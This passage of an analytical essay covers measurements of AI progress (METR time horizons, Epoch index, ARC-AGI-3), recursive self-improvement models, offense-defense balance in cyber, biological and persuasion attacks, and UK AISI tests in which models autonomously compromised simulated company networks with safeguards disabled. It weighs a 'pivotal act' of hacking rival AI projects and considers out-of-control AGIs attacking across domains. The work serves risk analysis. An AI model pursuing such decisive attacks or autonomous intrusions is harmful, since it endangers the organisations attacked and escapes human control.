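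Part of this acceleration came from the new tasks. On the old set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days. The new set lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper.

METR explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that a time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an AI can work by itself, as people often assume, and that AI systems usually finish a task several times faster than a person. The specialists METR hires come to each task without any background on it, as a new employee would, and the tasks have clear goals that a computer can check. On METR's tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

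### Where the scale runs out

In March 2026, METR (2026) reported that its curve-fitting software had been making every curve slightly too flat. Fixing the mistake reduced the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. The corrected figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, was 11 hours and 59 minutes. But Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's interval for this model ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, so METR had too few failures to locate the limit of its ability.

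Near the top of the scale, small measurement choices can change a model's estimated time horizon a lot. Leaving out the tasks that METR has made public lowers the horizon of Opus 4.6 to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Most of the difference comes from a few AI research engineering tasks on which the model did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these tasks.

Failing short tasks can also lengthen a model's measured time horizon. Opus 4.6 sometimes fails tasks that take a person only a few minutes. These failures make the fitted curve slope more gently, so it reaches 50% success at a longer task length. When METR altered the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

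Measurements are least certain for the longest tasks. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. In May, METR added Anthropic's Mythos Preview to its chart at 16 hours or more, but warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

By then the ceiling was also interfering with forecasts. Ajeya Cotra of METR had predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of 2026, with an 80% chance that it would be below 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she writes that this soon began to look too low, because Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. But at one doubling every 89 days, Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would have grown to nearly ten hours in that time. The 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is slightly above this trend and the 7-hour estimate is below it, so the case for a jump above the trend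 depends on a handful of tasks.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that a task's difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes humans. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were only slightly harder. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with a fairly small gain in ability, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours took a much larger gain. The first generation of reasoning models moved through the easier range in 2024, which would have made progress that year look faster than it was. The later growth from one hour to five is better evidence of rapid progress.

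*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) introduced METR's newest task set in November, and its title describes the situation fairly. The new tasks are longer and more open-ended. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models do worse on tasks that require judgment. METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, and its staff did not find one of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

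### A steadier index and a sudden jump

The Epoch Capabilities Index has risen more evenly. According to Epoch AI, the best score rose from 150 for GPT-5 to 167 for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. That is about 16 points a year, close to the average of 14 since September 2024. But Epoch AI found one clear change of pace in April 2024, after which the best score rose about 90% faster than before.

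A steady rise on this index is compatible with METR's exponential trend in time horizon. A fixed number of points represents a fixed multiple of ability, so a straight line on the index corresponds to a constant doubling time. If both trends are accurate, each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to a rise of three to five points.

Scores on a single benchmark can rise far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to work out, and people can solve all of them. When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best AI score was 0.5%. By September, it had reached 62.7%, according to *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026).

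Much of this jump comes from the way percentages behave. A model far below a benchmark's level gets almost everything wrong even as it improves, then gains quickly in the middle of the scale and slowly near the top. Converting scores to odds corrects for this. A score of 0.5% means odds of about 1 to 200, the 30.2% that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored in July means 0.43 to 1, and 62.7% means about 1.7 to 1. The odds rose about 86-fold in the four months to July and nearly fourfold in the next six weeks, and both rates amount to doubling about every three weeks. This is only a rough check, since the score also depends on how efficiently a player solves each puzzle, but it shows no break in the trend between March and September.

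Progress on the benchmark was still very fast, much faster than on Epoch's index. Developers tend to work hard on a prominent benchmark that their models fail, so progress on it can be faster than progress in general. Scores also depend on the software around the model. On the same day, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with context-management features designed by OpenAI and 62.7% with the foundation's standard setup.

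A total can also start growing faster when none of its parts does. Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. But OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic about tenfold throughout. The total accelerated because Anthropic became a larger part of it. This would be a real acceleration only if Anthropic kept up its old growth rate at its new size.

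### The Olympiad forecasts

Christiano and Yudkowsky looked for a prediction on which their views of takeoff differed, and chose one about the International Mathematical Olympiad, a yearly contest for school students with six very hard problems. Christiano's LessWrong post *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022) records that he gave less than an 8% chance that an AI would perform at gold-medal level by 2025, while Yudkowsky gave more than 16%.

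In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI each announced that a model had scored 35 points out of 42, enough for gold. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, and by the usual rule for weighing evidence, the result should shift the odds toward his view by a factor of about two. Had no AI won gold, the odds should have shifted toward Christiano's view by a factor of only 1.1 (92% divided by 84%). Christiano had also given a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem, and neither model solved the sixth problem.

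A factor of two is weak evidence about takeoff, especially as AI had come close to gold the year before. In 2024, Google DeepMind's systems scored 28 points, one short of gold, although they took up to three days on a problem, while human contestants get four and a half hours for three. Christiano's view of progress implies that such an intermediate system would come first, but he was wrong about how soon it would appear.

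### The software feedback loop

A doubling time measured in 2026 is of little use for predicting progress in 2028 if AI begins to speed up its own development. The simplest model includes only software improvements, meaning better algorithms and training methods, on a fixed stock of chips, and assumes that AI does all the research. The outcome then depends on r, the number of times software performance doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

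Two effects pull in opposite directions. Ideas get harder to find, so each doubling of software takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. But the researchers are AI systems running on that software, so after each doubling they do twice as much research per month. Dividing one by the other gives

next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(1/r) ÷ 2.

Each doubling takes less time than the last if r is above 1, and more time if r is below 1, even though AI does all the work. In the table, the first doubling takes four months.

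| r | Successive doubling times in months | Doublings completed in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4, 8, 16 | 2 |
| 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | 3 |
| 1.2 | 4, 3.6, 3.2, 2.8 | 3 |
| 2 | 4, 2.8, 2, 1.4 | 6 |

With r = 2, software becomes 64 times as good in a year. The time between doublings shrinks so quickly that infinitely many would fit into less than 14 months, so r must fall at some point as software approaches its limits. With r = 1.2, the first year is hardly different from steady growth. Someone watching the early doublings might not know whether r was high or low until much of the time for a slower remedy had passed.

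In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of Forethought estimated that r would be between 0.4 and 3.6 when AI first automates this research, with a median of 1.2. They guessed that the resulting burst had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten years into one. These are judgments based on sparse data about how past software improved with research effort, and their range for r includes both values at which the feedback loop would take off and values at which it would fade.

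Real developers keep buying more chips, which speeds up progress relative to the assumption of a fixed supply. But experiments also need chips, and if research is waiting for experiments to finish, doubling the number of AI researchers will not double the research.

If AI's contribution to AI research created a strong feedback loop, the time horizon would grow hyperbolically, with each doubling quicker than the last. METR compared hyperbolic and exponential curves on models released from 2019 to March 2025 and found that the exponential fitted much better. AI did little AI research in that period, so the comparison shows only that nothing else was producing hyperbolic growth.

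### How much AI research AI does

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and the figures rely on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Even if Claude did that 26% instantly, research and development overall would go only 1.35 times as fast if the remaining 74% took as long as before. A larger speedup would have to come mainly from AI helping people with that remaining work.

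Code output has risen more than research has. Anthropic found that a typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. It warned that this figure almost certainly overstated the productivity gain, since line counts indicate little about code quality.

OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration*, estimated how often the company's agents succeed alone on real tasks, with the tasks sorted by how long they would take a person.

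| Length of research task | Success in March | Success in October |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Applying METR's formula to these four numbers, with each group of tasks set at its geometric midpoint, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. The horizon therefore doubled every five months, compared with every 89 days on METR's tasks. The horizons are also far shorter than on METR's tasks, where METR had already put Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more in the spring.

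This gap is central to the technologist Ramez Naam's case against predictions of imminent superintelligence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that benchmarks favor tidy tasks that a computer can score, while work inside OpenAI and Google is messy. He finds that at 80% reliability, OpenAI's horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than either METR's trend or *AI 2027* would predict. In the rough fit above, the 80% horizon likewise rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, though those lengths are far outside the range of the data. AI systems were having some success at longer tasks without becoming much more reliable at shorter ones.

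Naam's evidence is a good reason not to treat METR's time horizons as a measure of automation. It is weaker evidence about the trend, because people give harder tasks to better tools. OpenAI warns that its staff may have delegated different tasks as the models improved, which would hide some of the progress. Success rates also ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

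The amount of work OpenAI gives its agents has grown much faster than the apparent benefit. The Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) reports that the agents' daily work per researcher rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. Yet on OpenAI's internal version of Epoch AI's index, its best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only 17% more than Epoch AI's figure for the whole field. OpenAI's researchers credited people with most of the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, although one researcher said an agent had suggested important ones.

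OpenAI also asked staff what they would give up to keep their agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of the team. If 60% of a team with agents gets as much done as the whole team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. That is a large effect, but far short of fully automated research.

### Has Anthropic's pace doubled?

In September 2026, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 reported no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress. The same month, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham et al., 2026) concluded that the feedback loop was not yet self-sustaining. In November, a more detailed investigation pointed to a faster pace than the system card had.

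METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, the pace since October 2025 was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's staff spent eleven weeks inside the company and drew on internal test scores, data on training and about fifteen interviews.

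METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI, but stresses how uncertain that share is. If Anthropic's pace has exactly doubled, AI would account for 80 percentage points of the 100% increase, and without AI the company would be moving at 1.2 times its old pace.

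Staff gave much higher figures. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, they estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, double their estimate for an earlier model a few months before. METR gave these answers very little weight, but they may be consistent with its own estimate. If AI sped up 55% of the work twelvefold and left the rest unchanged, the company as a whole would work twice as fast.

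The report's main weakness is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. According to *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a summary of the report on the little-known site Bot Mutiny, other reasonable analyses of the published scores gave between 1.1 and 2.9 times the old pace. When METR included models from all developers, it got 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its later gains, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. METR also acknowledges that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow.

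Whether the change looks like a jump or an acceleration depends on which models one counts. The blog post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos followed by the old rate of progress, but adding three stronger models that Anthropic had not released turns the jump into a steeper line. According to the post, the Opus 5.5 system card had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5, which is compatible with its finding of no sustained doubling. The estimate then rose to 1.7 in the Claude Haiku 5.5 system card and, because of new internal models, to 1.9 in METR's report.

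According to the post, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year, and a doubling puts Anthropic several months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*. Naam finds that progress has been slower than in the same scenario. Both can be right, because Naam compares the length of the real tasks AI can do reliably, while METR estimates how quickly models improve with people still in charge of the research.

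A doubled pace is also compatible with Cunningham and colleagues' conclusion. If better tools double researchers' speed once, progress follows a steeper straight line. In a self-sustaining loop, progress would keep accelerating. One year of noisy scores is not enough to distinguish the two. METR saw no important bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of the conclusions. In a summary reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training by itself, though development could by default accelerate further.

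Anthropic had set itself a threshold at the point where AI speeds up research enough to fit two years of progress into one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that, by then, the company planned to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring all its internal AI development. In August, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. If a company with full access to its own data can be unsure whether it has passed such a point, a government that relies on public benchmarks would probably find out even later.

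The size of a lead depends mostly on whether all developers speed up together. In Kokotajlo's corrected model, a twelve-week lead shrinks to six weeks if both companies double their pace and the leader's idea lead stays the same. If only the leader doubles its pace, after a year its rival needs a year and twelve weeks to catch up, which is enough time for even the thirteen-month act described earlier. The published figures do not show such a split, since the gap between METR's 1.9 for Anthropic and its 1.4 for all developers may come from the benchmarks. But the conditions for one exist, because Anthropic finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026 that its own researchers could use and its competitors could not.

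## When does more AI favor defense over attack?

An AI that can do research can usually also find flaws in software, which people can then exploit or repair. Advocates of a pivotal act mostly expect attackers to gain more from such abilities. Whether they are right depends on the kind of attack and on how far AI has already improved.

Military writers often express the offense–defense balance, the relative ease of attack and defense, as a ratio. If an attacker has to spend $3 million to defeat a defender who has spent $1 million, the balance is 3:1. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) point out that a fixed ratio implicitly assumes that $6 million would also be just enough to defeat $2 million. In their models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, the balance shifts as both sides invest more, first toward attackers and later toward defenders.

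In the invasion model, the defender doesn't know where the attacker will strike, so it spreads its army evenly along the border. The attacker masses its army at a few points, but only a limited number of soldiers can usefully fight in one place. Suppose the border has ten points with room for one division each, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every one it defeats. If each side has one division, the attacker sends all of it to one point, where it meets a tenth of a division, and 0.8 of a division gets through. With three divisions each, 1.2 get through, and with four, 0.8. With five each, none get through, because the half division at each point is enough to stop a full one.

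France did not extend the Maginot Line along the Belgian border, partly because of the cost, and the German army went around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe, who use this as their historical example, think France would plausibly have done better if both countries had had twice the resources.

Writers also use "offense-defense balance" to mean how much damage an attack does or how difficult the attack is. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) therefore argues that asking which way AI will shift the balance is more useful than asking which side is ahead.

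### A hundred flaws

Suppose a program has 100 flaws, and attackers can use a flaw only if they find it and the defenders do not. If the two sides search independently, then

usable flaws = 100 × attackers' chance of finding each flaw × defenders' chance of missing it.

The table shows what happens as both sides get better at the same rate.

| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Flaws attackers find | Flaws they can use | Chance they can use at least one |
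|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25 | over 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 90 | 9 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 99 | about 1 | 63% |
| 0.999 | almost 100 | 0.1 | 10% |

When both sides search badly, they rarely find the same flaws. If each side has a 0.1 chance of finding any given flaw, the defenders' work only reduces the attackers' supply from ten flaws to nine. The security researcher Eric Rescorla once argued that looking for flaws achieves little for defenders because attackers would seldom have found the same ones, and he is right in this case. If the chance is 0.9, the defenders' work cuts the supply from 90 to nine. Better AI raises the chance for both sides, which helps attackers until it reaches 0.5 and helps defenders after that.

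The effort an attacker needs relative to the defender's also changes. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's version of the model, each unit of effort finds one flaw until none are left. To expect nine usable flaws, an attacker needs 10 units of effort if the defender uses 10, only 18 if the defender uses 50, and 90 if the defender uses 90. If the defender uses more than 91, no amount of effort is enough.

The last column matters more than the average if a single flaw is enough for a catastrophe. The forum post *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* calls this the "many-to-one" problem, since defenders have to secure many weak points and attackers need only one. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 removes most of the usable flaws, but an attacker who needs only one is still almost certain to succeed. Defenders have to find nearly every flaw before the danger falls much.

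These numbers are based on the assumptions that the two sides search independently, that defenders repair every flaw as soon as they find it, and that no new flaws appear. The first assumption may make defense look too weak, because two sides using similar AI tools might tend to find the same flaws. If each side finds 50 flaws and 40 of them are the same, instead of the 25 expected from independent searches, the attackers can use only 10. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention that highly optimized tools might overlap more in what they find than human searchers do, but they had no data on this and call the short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

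The other two assumptions make defense look too strong. If defenders find 99% of the flaws but have repaired only half of those when the attack comes, attackers who also find 99% can use about 50. AI also helps people write more software, which will have flaws of its own. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), Andrew Lohn expects AI to increase the number and complexity of products to defend, but also to help designers make them less vulnerable. If the number of flaws doubled to 200 while each side still found 90, attackers could use about 50 instead of nine. To win in the long run, defenders have to find flaws faster than programmers create them.

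Defenders can also stop an attacker who has a usable flaw if they notice the intrusion in time. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) finds that the chance of at least one breach depends heavily on how fast defenders detect intruders compared with how fast intruders get past each defense. In a simple version with invented numbers, if detection is nine times as fast, an intruder gets past each defense 10% of the time and past three in a row 0.1% of the time. If detection is only three times as fast, the intruder gets past each defense 25% of the time, so defenders need five defenses for the same protection.

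AI may change these speeds less than it changes the search for flaws. Attackers already scan networks automatically, and stolen files can't travel faster than the network allows. Defenders can also slow attackers by limiting transfers, locking accounts or requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

### Software, pathogens, power stations and people

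Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough for defense to win eventually. First, a fully defended point must be almost safe. Second, defenders must be able to defend every point fully if they invest enough. Third, when they invest less, attackers must be able to find a gap. Fourth, an attack that fails at every point must fail as a whole. Domains differ most clearly on the second condition, because AI can multiply some kinds of defense much more easily than others.

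Software comes closest to meeting all four. Once a developer has written a fix, copying it takes almost no effort, so a thousandfold increase in AI labor can become something like a thousandfold increase in defense. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence that was published in February, mentions that AI could rewrite large codebases to make them more secure. This could remove whole classes of flaws at once.

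Defense against pathogens needs physical production. PauseAI's *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, a page by a group that campaigns to halt AI development, notes that a virus replicates itself, while people have to make and distribute every dose of a vaccine. If infections double every four days, a thousand become about a million in 40 days. An AI that designed a vaccine on the first day would save the usual design time, but factories and clinics would still need their usual time to make and distribute the doses. More AI on both sides could therefore produce many more pathogen designs without many more doses.

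*You don't understand the offense defense balance pt 1*, a forum post, says that people who work on biosecurity often call it "offense-dominant" but hope that new technology will reverse this. The post sees merit in the idea but argues that many people misunderstand it. Defenders also have options other than vaccines. Bostrom suggests, for example, that a few closely monitored companies make DNA to order, so that laboratories no longer own DNA synthesis machines. Even an attacker with an excellent design would then need a supplier. This works only while the machines are hard to build, but it doesn't require anyone to outproduce a virus.

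Physical infrastructure is harder to defend than software because someone has to build and install the protection at every site. It may also be impossible to defend fully. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model of missile defense in which

hits = missiles fired × chance that an unstopped missile hits × (chance that an interceptor misses)^(interceptors per missile).

If defenders fire one interceptor at each missile, 20% of interceptors miss, and half of the missiles that get through hit the target, then ten missiles produce one hit and 100 produce ten. Both sides have spent ten times as much, and the target is worse off. Defenders could reverse this only by filling the air with interceptors, which would get in one another's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might manage it, since drones can hover, coordinate and take on several attackers in turn, but they call this far from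 certain.

Persuasion fits the model worst. Nobody can make a person immune to every future lie the way a developer can remove a flaw from a program, so even the first condition fails. Garfinkel and Dafoe left attacks that rely on deceiving people to future research. Institutions can still limit the damage from any one deception. If a fake message fools 10% of employees, and two employees who judge independently must approve a payment, the attacker succeeds 1% of the time. The benefit shrinks if an AI can write messages that fool both employees for the same reason.

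### Bostrom's vulnerable world

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put any back. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some gray. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. He imagines that physicists had found an easy way to set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery. Banning the research would only have delayed the method's rediscovery, and no government could have collected all the glass and metal.

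His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing forbidden acts, and the world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems. People's motives also vary so much that a few would destroy civilization even if doing so greatly harmed them. By devastation he means something at least as bad as killing 15% of the world's population or cutting world output by more than half for over a decade. He considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

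A technology can be a black ball because it is very easy to use or because it is very destructive. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. But if they could use that year to make a pathogen that kills billions, Bostrom expects someone would destroy civilization within a few years.

The number of people with the capability matters just as much. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and could not be deterred. At a rate of one in a million, a group of ten thousand people with access has a 1% chance of including at least one such person, while a group of ten million almost certainly includes one. A dangerous AI that only a few companies can use is therefore a very different problem from an open-weight model with the same abilities. Bostrom estimates that halving the number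 of dangerous people would reduce the risk by only 5–10%, because the number it would take to devastate civilization is uncertain by several orders of magnitude.

Another kind of black ball would give powerful states a strong reason to use it first. Bostrom names AI among the technologies that might do this. Closer policing of individuals would do little to help, since the danger comes from the states.

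He concludes that a general ability to survive black balls would require both extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He illustrates the policing with a world where everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts an officer to suspicious behavior. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He admits that such a system could entrench a tyranny, and he doesn't say whether the benefits outweigh the dangers.

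Bostrom's argument does not settle whether a pivotal act or a pivotal process is better. It describes a condition the world might have to reach, which states could do through treaties and domestic laws. But he also writes that, as far as the hypothesis is concerned, it would "theoretically be satisfactory" if one dominant superpower could impose a solution on everyone in an emergency. On either route, most of the work has to come early, because a surveillance system would take many years to build and international agreements often take decades, while a disaster might come with only hours or days of warning.

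### Accelerating defense

Governments could also try to avoid this condition by changing the order in which technologies arrive. Bostrom had earlier proposed differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. Even if people eventually invent everything they can, a vaccine is far more useful if it exists before the matching pathogen does.

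In *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, restates a program he proposed about a year earlier. The "d" stands for decentralized, democratic and defensive, and "acc" for acceleration. He wants technology to advance quickly with an emphasis on defense, and he worries about both superintelligent AI and people permanently losing power. His program is a pivotal process because many developers each strengthen part of the world's defenses, and nobody needs to gain control over the others.

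According to the news site Coinlive, Buterin's essay proposes not only defensive technology but also making the users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable, and preparing a global "soft pause" that would work through industrial-scale hardware. Such a pause could be a step in a pivotal process if many governments agreed to it beforehand, but it would be much closer to a pivotal act if one government controlled it.

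Bostrom accepts that developing defense first can gain time, but this is not a lasting solution if attack still has the advantage once both technologies are mature. Delay during the dangerous middle stretch is valuable in the example of the 100 flaws because defense wins in the end. In the missile model, defense never reaches that point, so delay only postpones the problem.

In the title of a 2022 post, the AI researcher Steven Byrnes asked about the hardest opponent: *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* Punishment may not deter such an AGI, which could attack with software, pathogens and persuasion at the same time. Defenders would then need adequate protection in each domain, because strong software would not make up for slow vaccine production. If AIs under human control can protect every domain, their many owners can share the work. If they can't, somebody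 has to prevent an out-of-control AGI from appearing, which could take a pivotal act or a treaty that many governments enforce.

### Must one actor stop everyone?

Attackers have the advantage in many areas without causing a catastrophe. Burglars, for example, can break most windows. The advantage justifies a pivotal act only if one successful attack, or many combined, would be catastrophic, enough people are able and willing to attack, and punishment and control over materials can't stop them. These conditions could all hold for an easily made pathogen. They are less likely to all hold for cyberattacks, because most attackers want money or secrets and would lose from a general collapse.

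For states, a larger attacking advantage does not always mean more harm. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage and worst when attack has a moderate one, because they then pay for large armies and still fight large wars. When attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but smaller and quicker. This result is not reassuring about AI that could kill everyone, since a short war with such a weapon would be the worst outcome. But it does mean that a modest shift toward defense could make matters worse if it only moves the world from a large attacking advantage to a moderate one.

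Even if every dangerous project must be stopped, many actors could share the work. Two hundred governments could each carry out Bostrom's preventive policing within their own borders. The case for a single actor also assumes that some governments will refuse or fail, and that the others cannot persuade or compel them in time. That assumption concerns politics and the speed of AI progress rather than the offense–defense balance. A single actor would also have to be thorough. By Bostrom's reasoning about halving the number of dangerous people, disabling half of the world's reckless AI projects might reduce the danger only slightly.

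An advantage for attackers makes it easier for the leader to disable its rivals' systems. But it also exposes the leader's own systems, and the leader has to keep the advantage for as long as new projects keep appearing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the balance also depends in part on policy decisions about access to models, research funding and deployment standards. The leading developer makes some of these decisions itself.

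Suppose the leader's AI finds 90% of the flaws in a widely used system, while everyone else's AI finds 50%. If the leader gives its findings to the defenders, other attackers can use only five of every 100 flaws. If it keeps its findings secret so that it can disable rival projects, it can use 45. But until it acts, the system's users are exposed to other attackers who can use 25, five times as many as if the leader had shared its findings.

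## How strong is AI-enabled attack in 2026, and is it enough for a decisive act?

Hacking rival projects to disable them is the kind of pivotal act closest to present technology, because it needs no new weapons or factories. In 2026, AI models became able to take over simulated company networks without human help. The most detailed public evidence comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, often before their release.

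One of AISI's tests, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the test, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. It also succeeded 73% of the time at shorter expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

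The simulated network was an easy target because the model started with access to it, nobody was defending it, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that by May, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had also finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 and solved a second simulation, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. Cooling Tower focuses on operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment.

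AISI also estimates a time horizon for cyber tasks, using an 80% success rate. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, and in February 2026 it revised the figure to 4.7 months. The revision raises the implied yearly growth from just under threefold to almost sixfold. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends, and AISI could not tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster trend. Its test set had almost no tasks hard enough to measure further progress. Only six tasks took people eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time, even under the computation limit AISI had set to keep results comparable over time.

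### A harder network

AISI then spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with much stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve it.

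On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that both OpenAI models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. The number of runs comes from Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, and the times and costs come from Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
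|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security staff to respond to an intrusion, and it was smaller and simpler than most real company networks. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned that the results do not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. He also cautioned that they don't show a model evading a capable security team, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks by themselves.

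The tests may also understate what a determined user could do. AISI called its results "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). Larger budgets, better supporting software or a human expert guiding the model could improve them. A leading developer planning a decisive act would have all three, and perhaps a stronger, unreleased model.

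### What OpenAI means by "Critical"

OpenAI rates its own models for dangerous capabilities, and in February 2026 it released the first one that it treated as "High" in cybersecurity. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) said the company could not rule out that the forthcoming Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". On September 1, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra had reached that level.

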